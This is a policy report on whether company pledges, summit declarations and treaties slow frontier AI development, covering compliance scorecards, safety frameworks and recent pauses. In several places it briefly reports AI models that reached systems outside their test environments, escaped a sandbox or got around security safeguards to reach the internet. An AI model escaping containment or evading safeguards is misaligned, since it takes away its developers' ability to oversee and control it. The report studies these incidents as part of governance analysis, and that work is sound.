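# Do voluntary and international agreements constrain AI development?

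## What would it mean for an agreement to constrain AI development?

Agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) are promises that companies or governments make about how they will build, test, release or use AI systems. Most concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a few companies develop, mostly in the United States and China. The first prominent agreements date from 2023. In July seven companies made safety promises to the White House, and in November governments met at Bletchley Park in England and signed a declaration on AI safety. More have followed every year since. In December 2026 six American companies accepted deadlines for hiring outside safety auditors.

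An agreement constrains AI development if it makes developers move more slowly or build something different from what they would have built without it. An agreement can be useful without doing either. For example, a promise to publish test results may help regulators and researchers a good deal without changing the pace of development.

### Kinds of agreement

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that no law requires it to make or keep. The White House promises of 2023 are one example. The policy archive AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists only the private sector as having enacted them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is another example ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general). Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'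 Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump told reporters that it was morally binding. The White House attached dates to the accord in December, but the pledges stayed voluntary, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

A non-binding declaration is a statement that governments sign without taking on a legal duty. Signing one requires a government to give up little. In February 2026 the United States joined more than 80 countries in signing a declaration in New Delhi, according to MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026). The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that the head of the American delegation argued at the same summit for rejecting global governance of AI.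 The two positions were compatible because the declaration stressed voluntary measures led by industry.

A code of practice is a detailed list of measures that companies may choose to follow. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, published one for AI developers in October 2023. The European Union's code of July 2025 matters more because it explains how companies can meet their legal duties under the EU's AI Act, which apply whether or not they sign the code.

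Among agreements, only treaties bind states under international law. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, opened the first treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. It deals with the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit how capable a model may become. A legally binding agreement can therefore be less strict than a voluntary one. A treaty may require only what states already do, whereas a company may have to give up a product to keep a voluntary promise.

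### What an agreement could limit

Developers train a frontier model by running very large amounts of data through a program and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Training takes computing power, or compute, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). An agreement could cap the compute used to train any one model, which would limit scale directly. A cap that rose on a fixed schedule would also limit speed. None of the agreements in the table below contains such a cap. The AI Act sets a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, above which a developer takes on extra duties but may continue training.

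An agreement can also intervene at release. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a US government centre assess early versions of their models before public release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Such testing delays a release only if someone acts on a bad result. Even if a model is never released, the company that built it can still use it internally, including to help design its successor.

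Agreements can also govern how companies build models, for instance how they guard the weights against theft or watch for dangerous behaviour during training. The September accord is mainly of this kind. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. Such measures may make development safer without slowing it.

The remaining option is to prohibit certain uses of AI without restricting the models themselves. The United States and China reached an understanding of this type in 2024, to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) treats it as a starting point for further talks. Their later steps concern communication. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Fortune's *China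 and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They also planned a dialogue for November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the agenda included sharing testing methods.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, contain the clause that comes closest to limiting development itself. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy describing which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In the full text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies agree to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risk below those thresholds. How much this constrains a company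 depends on how it defines its thresholds, which it does itself, with outside advice "as appropriate". Each company also judges whether its own models have crossed them, and can revise its approach later if it explains the change publicly.

| Date | Agreement | Kind | Who agreed to what |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Company promise | Seven companies at first, 16 in the end: eight promises on testing, security and disclosure |
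| October 2023 | G7 code of conduct | Code of practice | Developers that choose to follow it: assess risks, report on them, secure their models |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Non-binding declaration | 28 signatories, by MeriTalk's count: a shared statement on AI safety |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Company promise | 16 companies listed in AGORA, more later: publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds |
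| September 2024 | Council of Europe convention | Treaty | States that ratify it: keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| November 2024 | Understanding on nuclear weapons | Non-binding declaration | United States and China: keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Non-binding declaration | About 60 governments, without the United States and Britain: inclusive and sustainable AI |
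| July 2025 | EU code for general-purpose AI | Code of practice | Companies that sign: set ways of meeting duties under the AI Act |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Non-binding declaration | More than 80 countries, according to MeriTalk: voluntary, industry-led measures |
| May 2026 | US testing agreements | Company promise | Google, Microsoft and xAI, as GigaLaw reported: government tests before release |
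| September 2026 | Incident channel | Non-binding declaration | United States and China, according to Fortune: communicate about AI incidents |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Company promise | Six companies, named by Mascellino: internal controls, audits and board oversight, with first deadlines on 31 December |

Testing and disclosure, or the machinery for them, fill most of the last column. Speed and scale do not appear in it.

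### Compliance and effectiveness

Compliance means doing what an agreement says. Effectiveness is the difference the agreement makes compared with what would have happened without it. People often take evidence of the one for evidence of the other, and the standard warning against this comes from three political scientists, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*

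Downs and colleagues were replying to scholars they called the managerial school, who had found that states mostly comply with international treaties although hardly anyone punishes those that don't. These scholars inferred that punishment matters little, and that states break treaties mainly because the wording is vague, they lack the means to comply, or circumstances have changed. Downs and colleagues agreed that compliance is high but rejected the inference, because states choose which treaties to make and seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to be broken. High compliance may mean that states keep whatever they sign or that they sign only what is easy to keep, and we cannot tell which from the compliance figures.

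Their illustration is a school board member who wants to know whether rehearsals matter. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that has cut none. She counts few mistakes in either district and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but she hasn't checked whether the orchestras that rehearse less have switched to easier pieces.

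Downs and colleagues define the depth of cooperation as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow agreement requires little or no departure. One of their examples is SALT II, an arms treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979. It required real cuts in launchers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, close to what both sides had planned anyway.

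The same thing can happen with an AI company. Suppose a company plans to test nine of its next ten models for dangerous capabilities, promises a government that it will test nine, and does so. It has complied fully, but the promise has changed nothing. A second company plans to test five of its next ten models, makes the same promise, and tests eight. It has broken its promise, but it has tested three more models than it otherwise would have.

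Let *b* be the number of models that a company would have tested without an agreement, *p* the number it promises to test, and *a* the number it actually tests. Compliance is *a*/*p*, depth is *p* − *b*, and the effect is *a* − *b*.

| | *b* | *p* | *a* | Compliance | Depth | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 9 | 9 | 9 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Second company | 5 | 9 | 8 | 89% | 4 | 3 |

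Published scorecards of AI companies measure something like *a*/*p*. For instance, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave 16 companies an average score of 52 percent for their publicly disclosed behaviour. That is poor compliance, at least as far as outsiders can see, but the score doesn't measure *b*. The promises may still have changed how some companies behaved, and even a score of 100 percent would not have proved that they changed any company's behaviour.

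Nobody observes *b*, so it has to be estimated. Downs and colleagues suggest two stand-ins, the state of affairs when the parties sign and the trend up to that point, and they admit that both are crude. In a fast-moving field the two can give opposite answers. If the compute behind the largest models is growing fourfold a year, and developers agree to stay within twice today's level for the next twelve months, the agreement looks loose compared with today's level, but it halves what they would have used on the trend. The SALT interim agreement of 1972 was the reverse case. It froze launchers for intercontinental missiles at their existing number, which looks strict compared with the state of affairs at signing but loose compared with the trend, because the United States had none under construction and the Soviet Union could finish the ones it was building.

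Parties may settle for a shallow agreement even when a deeper one would leave them all better off, because deeper agreements are harder to enforce. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100 percent. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating, so deterring cheating takes a heavier threat of retaliation. With the values they chose, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5 percent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and do not carry over to AI, but the pattern probably does wherever a developer could gain by pressing ahead while its rivals hold back.

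Downs and colleagues' argument does not apply to every agreement, and they concede that it "fizzles" if few important ones involve a temptation to cheat. A channel for reporting AI incidents plausibly involves no such temptation, since both governments want it to work and neither gains much by letting it fail. High compliance with an agreement like that is good news. A shallow agreement can also be worth having. Downs and colleagues object only to treating its record of compliance as evidence that states would comply as well with a demanding one.

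### Four tests for any agreement

These distinctions give four questions to put to any agreement that might constrain AI development:

1. Does it require a change from what the parties were already doing or planning?
2. Do the parties make that change?
3. Would the change have happened anyway?
4. Did the activity move elsewhere?

Judging whether an agreement requires a change requires its text and some knowledge of the parties' plans, and sometimes even the text isn't public. An American executive order of 2 June 2026 rests on a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. Three months later, a group of advocates was still asking the president to publish the framework, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Even a public text can leave it unclear whether a party must change anything. The September accord has each company form an internal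 team to monitor safety, which is a change only for companies that don't already have one.

Compliance means that the parties do what they agreed to do, and someone has to be able to check whether they have. Under the accord, outside auditors will do this. The companies are to hire them by 31 December 2026, but Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

A company can make every change it promised for reasons unrelated to the promise. Before the accord, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside the test environments, and Mascellino links the accord's wording on hacking to those disclosures. If the three companies contain their models better in 2027, the accord may be the reason, but so may embarrassment over the incidents or fear of lawsuits. Comparing them with companies that had similar incidents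 but did not sign, if any exist, would help show whether the accord made a difference.

Economists call it leakage when a restricted activity shifts to places or parties outside an agreement. Suppose that the signatories to an agreement would have trained ten very large models, but agree to train only six and keep to it. If developers outside the agreement then train three more than they had planned, because customers and engineers have moved to them, the world has one fewer model rather than four fewer. The accord has six signatories, all American. Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer are outside it, so if its controls ever slowed its signatories down, their customers could go elsewhere.

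## Have AI companies kept their promises to governments?

AI companies have made three main sets of promises to governments: to the White House in 2023, at the Seoul summit in 2024, and to the White House again in September 2026. They have mostly kept the earlier promises that were easy to keep, such as describing what their models can do, but have often fallen short on those that were difficult or awkward. It is too early to tell whether they will keep to the 2026 accord.

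### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Eight more companies followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. Each of the 16 made essentially the same eight promises:

1. to test models for dangerous abilities, using outside testers as well as its own staff
2. to share information about risks with other companies and with governments
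3. to protect the weights of unreleased models from theft
4. to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for instance by paying bounties
5. to develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and images
6. to publish what its models can do, what they cannot do and what they are unsuitable for
7. to study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
8. to build AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and cancer

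The July text covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market. In September the White House changed the text to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. The promises were to last until laws on the same subjects took effect.

The White House did not arrange any checks on whether companies kept these promises, so Wang and colleagues ran their own. They split the text of the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then looked for documents that each company had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point for each indicator that its own documents showed it had met. Leaks and news reports did not affect the score. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

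The promise to protect model weights shows how the scoring works. It has three indicators: security practices for the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which employees can access the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each showed evidence of two, Google and Amazon each showed evidence of one, and the other 11 companies showed evidence of none. Together, the 16 companies scored 8 out of a possible 48 points, or 17 percent, the lowest score for any of the eight promises.

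A company's overall score is its share of the 30 points. OpenAI came first with 25 points (83 percent) and Apple last with 4 (13 percent). Wang and colleagues put the average score at 52 percent in the first version of their study and at 54 percent in the published version.

Some of these points were easy to get. Companies that make no audio or image models still got all four points for marking AI-generated content, which added 13 percentage points to their totals. All 16 companies got a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum because they had joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, whether or not they shared anything there. All 16 also reported what their models can do, as any company selling a model probably would. In Downs and colleagues' terms, that part of the agreement was shallow. Companies earned fewer points for things they had less reason to do anyway. Only OpenAI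 and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, which they did by letting the AI Safety Institute test their models. Eight companies showed no evidence of encouraging outsiders to report flaws.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months before the study's cut-off, so the July group's two-month head start probably explains little of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises were closer to how the July signatories already did business. Inflection's score supports this, since it signed in July but got only 37 percent, the same as September signatories Adobe and Palantir. The other six July signatories all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, and all scored at least 67 percent. Being an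 established frontier developer seems to have mattered more than signing early.

All these scores depend on what companies chose to publish. Only one of the eight promises, on public reporting, required them to publish anything, so a zero means that the researchers found no evidence, and the company may still have kept its promise in private. This matters most for the security of model weights, where a careful company might say nothing to avoid helping thieves. Silence is harder to excuse when the promise is to pay outsiders for finding flaws, because a company that does this has good reason to advertise it.

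Disclosure can also make a company look better than it is. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI got full marks for testing. Yet an OpenAI whistleblower had told the Washington Post that the company rushed GPT-4o through internal tests in a week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a review of the commitments a year after the first signings. In the same review, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, points out that the promise on bounty programmes is worded so loosely that a programme can exclude many flaws in the models themselves and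 still arguably satisfy it.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues suggest that each company publish a report six months after signing, setting out what it has done about each promise and whether it would have done so anyway. These reports would also help with the harder question of whether the promises changed anything. Companies would have a reason to exaggerate, but even exaggerated claims would give outsiders something specific to check.

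### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The Seoul commitments, which 16 companies made and four more later joined, were more demanding on paper. The British government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, highlighted the companies' promise not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below their own thresholds.

Nobody can check a promise about an extreme case until the case arises, but outsiders could check whether each company published a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In March 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list that the AI-testing organisation METR maintains, contained frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories, including a draft from xAI. Six companies had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only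 summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

In December 2025, METR still listed the same six companies as missing a framework. They included all three Chinese signatories, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also noted. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had still not published one by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine leading developers.

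The Midas Project, a watchdog group, applied a stricter test by asking whether each of the original 16 companies had met every component of the promise. It concluded in February 2025 that most had not, according to a press release published by the Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Meta and xAI were among those that fell short, although METR lists both as having published.

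The deadline probably did lead some companies to write frameworks that they would otherwise have written later or not at all. Companies began publishing such policies in September 2023, eight months before Seoul, so the promise to publish required little of the earliest ones. But METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the frameworks, covered only three in its first edition of August 2024, and seven months later there were twelve. Companies that never signed offer a rough comparison. Of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, five of the seven signatories have published a framework, while the two non-signatories, Alibaba and DeepSeek, have not. This is weak evidence, because both non-signatories are Chinese and no Chinese signatory had published a framework either, so nationality may explain the difference as much as the promise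 does.

Publishing a framework is also a much smaller step than agreeing to stop. A framework needs three parts to match the Seoul text fully and make the promise work: thresholds of dangerous capability, conditions for halting release and conditions for halting development. Of the 20 companies that made the promise, 12 published a framework. By METR's classification in December 2025, nine of the twelve frameworks had thresholds, nine had conditions for halting release and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six had all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

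Even these parts are often vague. Under the Seoul text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable definition. Most companies also wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision. A company with a framework like that could continue development in almost any circumstances and still claim to be following it.

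Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic the highest score, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. They admit that low scores may be natural in a young field, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lends this some support, noting that nobody yet has clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk from AI or for linking them to what a model can do. But immaturity does not fully explain the low scores. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best practice of any of its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where companies could borrow familiar arrangements from other industries, such as internal audits and a senior executive responsible for risk. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

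The Future of Life Institute graded frameworks too, through a panel of outside experts:

| Company | Signed at Seoul | Framework by June 2026 | Conditions for halting, according to METR (December 2025) | Grade for safety framework, Future of Life Institute (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Release and development | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Release and development | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Release and development | C |
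| Meta | Yes | Yes | Release and development | C− |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Release only | D |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | No | None published | D− |
| Mistral | Yes | No | None published | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | Not covered | D− |
| DeepSeek | No | No | Not covered | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba each got a grade above F without publishing a framework, largely because of the Chinese rules they work under. Alibaba therefore scored higher than Mistral, even though Mistral made promises at Seoul and Alibaba did not.

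These grades should be read with caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for action against catastrophic AI risks and that several of its graders share its concerns. The grades also don't independently confirm what Stelling and colleagues found, because the institute used indicators and evidence from SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues did their work. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, because their customers then decide which safety controls to add. That may be a fair complaint about its grade, but Mistral was already releasing weights when it signed at Seoul and promised to publish a framework.

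The institute's reviewers judged that four of the companies with better grades, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some now make pausing depend on what their competitors do. All four are among the six companies whose frameworks had contained every part that the Seoul promise requires.

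The text of the Seoul commitments in AGORA lets signatories revise their approach after explaining the change publicly, and this applies even to the commitment about stopping. A company that gives its reasons can therefore drop the part most likely to constrain it and still comply. Stelling and colleagues did find revisions that weakened a framework without a clear justification, and those look like breaches.

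### The White House accord of 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, where "Super Intelligence" means AI in general, came after the incidents in which models reached systems outside their test environments. It calls for four layers of control, from a company's own safeguards up to its board.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed on 29 September. Microsoft and Amazon did not, although both had signed in 2023 and at Seoul.

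A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty under it, but could still face government action under other laws. In June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department used export-control powers to order the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its release. Companies may well keep a voluntary promise to a government with this power, at least for as long as the government cares about the promise.

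The White House's 3 December announcement set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for both the internal teams and the outside auditors, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the companies must choose their auditors. Auditors can begin by examining each company's existing controls, but the six sets of results will be hard to compare until there is a common standard.

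Wang and colleagues recommended that future promises be precise, suited to the companies making them, and open to public checking. The accord is more precise than the 2023 promises, since it asks companies to hire an auditor by a certain date, and more open to checking, since someone outside the company's own staff will look at its controls. How much the public learns will depend on how much of the auditors' findings is published. The accord does less well at suiting its signatories, since Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, signed up to the same four layers as OpenAI.

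The internal team may be new to at least one signatory, since the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. If SpaceX forms one by the deadline, the accord will be a plausible reason for the change. Anthropic and OpenAI already have people who do such work, so the outside auditor is probably the harder part for them.

### Are such promises worth having?

Supporters of voluntary promises mostly point to speed and flexibility. Several people told Transformer in 2024 that the White House commitments were a good first step because governments could get them faster than legislation and see how a policy worked before writing it into law. Wang and colleagues add that companies can try different ways of meeting a promise, can aim at something more useful than minimising their legal risk, and can follow one approach in several countries. These advantages matter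 because a rule on AI may be out of date by the time a legislature passes it.

Promises also give outsiders something to hold companies to. Outsiders could grade twelve safety frameworks only because companies had written them. Stelling and colleagues argue that when one company commits to a measure, its competitors find it harder to claim that the measure is impractical.

The case against voluntary promises begins with the lack of penalties for breaking them. A company can sign, take the credit and then do little, and vague wording makes this hard to prove. Wang and colleagues warn that a promise can create the illusion of significant action when nothing has changed, and they think voluntary measures are less likely to succeed where companies must act together. The promise to stop at a danger threshold is one such measure, because a company that stops alone may lose customers to the rest.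 Companies' behavior since Seoul fits this view, as they have been readier to publish frameworks than to keep their pledges to pause.

The promises seem to work reasonably well for getting companies to write policies and describe their products, but badly for getting a company to give up something that its competitors will keep. Chris Painter of METR told Transformer that the industry would eventually need "external assessments with teeth". The accord provides for outside assessments but no means of enforcing them.

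The best argument for the promises is that they can serve as a template for law, as they already have. California now requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and the EU's code calls for similar documents from its signatories. But when a law relies on companies' own frameworks, their vagueness carries over into the law. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. For example, it would be hard to fine a company for continuing development if it had written only that it "may consider" a pause.

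## Has any AI company slowed down, and has the field?

Two leading companies slowed part of their work in 2026, though the field as a whole has sped up. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in late summer, and in November Anthropic put off training its next one until January. Neither company appears to have slowed because of a promise.

### How a safety framework is meant to work

Many companies published safety frameworks after promising to at Seoul. Such a framework is supposed to restrain a company by having it name a dangerous capability in advance, test its models for it, add particular safeguards if a model has it, and halt if the safeguards aren't ready. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, set out these steps in detail.

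One threshold in that policy was the ability to give people with a basic scientific education significant help in making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic promised to test a model thoroughly whenever it was notably more capable than the last one tested this way. This meant a fourfold rise in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of smaller improvements. Anthropic then had to show that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold. If it couldn't, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold and apply its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which covered misuse by customers and theft of the model's weights.

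The halt was a last resort. If the ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those failed, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause training of any equally capable model until the ASL-3 security measures were in place, but weak protection against misuse by customers would not have stopped training.

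Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, as METR describes it, a model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards against misuse before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI can therefore keep developing a model at the High level, with suitable security, while it works on the other safeguards.

Both frameworks had an escape clause. OpenAI's lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's clause, in a footnote, applied earlier, once a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning is that one more dangerous model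 adds little risk when a similar one already exists, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest.

### When the halt might have applied

In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed the weapons threshold, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards. These were ready, and no halt followed. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to build better filters for blocking dangerous requests and answers. This is plausible, and would mean the policy changed what the company built, even if it did not change how fast. But some other developers have built similar filters, so Anthropic might have built them without the policy.

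A second case came in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. The threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. If the model had crossed it, the company would have had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic (2026) decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the threshold in a new version of the policy and kept only a much higher one, for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress.

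Anthropic had loosened its requirements before. In October 2024 it turned a threshold for AI that can copy itself and survive independently into a "checkpoint" that triggers more tests rather than stronger safeguards. On 14 May 2025, in the month it applied ASL-3, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that the security standard had to stop. It gave reasons each time, some of them good. For instance, stopping a rogue employee from stealing the weights does little about the main weapons risk, which involves many people using an unguarded model. But a company that can revise a threshold as its models approach it is unlikely ever to have to halt.

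### Did Anthropic drop its promise to pause?

In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, as PC Gamer reported in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, also conclude that the company dropped the commitment, although it kept its existing safeguards.

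The old promise was weaker than many people believed, because the escape clause made it conditional. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

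Some conditional promises remain. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company will delay development in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but no strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. That delay ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. Anthropic may pause in other situations but has not promised to.

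Anthropic's main argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may let less careful rivals take the lead. It also found the thresholds much harder to apply than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared. Later stages might also have needed security that no company could achieve alone, such as protection against the most capable state hackers.

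Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They would rather the company say honestly what it will do than make a commitment it wouldn't keep. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the company as "basically giving up on hard commitments", but he too would rather it did so openly.

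The promise had some value while it lasted. Williams and Freund point out that it raised the reputational cost of releasing a model without adequate safeguards, and that a pause would have shown governments that Anthropic took the danger seriously. A published report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending a release is unlikely to have the same effect. Still, Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

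### Models that companies held back

Companies held models back before they had promised governments anything. In 2019 OpenAI kept the full version of its language model GPT-2 from the public for almost nine months because it feared misuse.

A promise may partly explain how Anthropic handled a more recent release. In November 2026 it released one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's policy commits it to keep up its protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do, which may explain the biology safeguards. The policy doesn't explain the cybersecurity safeguards, because version 3.0 removed its references to cyber operations, as Williams and Freund note. Anthropic had other reasons to be careful, including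 the US government's order in June suspending an earlier model, Fable 5.

OpenAI went further and paused frontier training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had done so, and moved resources to safety, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) dates a delay to September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet. The reports may describe one pause or two, but both attribute it to an incident. OpenAI's framework contains conditions for halting development, but a company might well stop after such an incident without any framework, if only to repair its security.

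### Anthropic's delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced three steps:

- Anthropic has delayed pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It has paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
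- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable.

Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. It is meant to give Anthropic time to protect its model weights better and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model acts as its developers intend. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to safety work.

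Anthropic presented these steps as voluntary, and its policy probably didn't require them. In the policy, Anthropic promises to delay when it is in the lead, but that condition would be hard to meet, since Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the delay is real. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining other models and already planned to move on to the next stage of work on them. If so, the delay would partly be a natural gap between training runs. The answer depends on what Anthropic had planned for November, which nobody outside can observe. The staff moves are harder to explain this way. Embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with employee-like access, may be able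 to check the rest.

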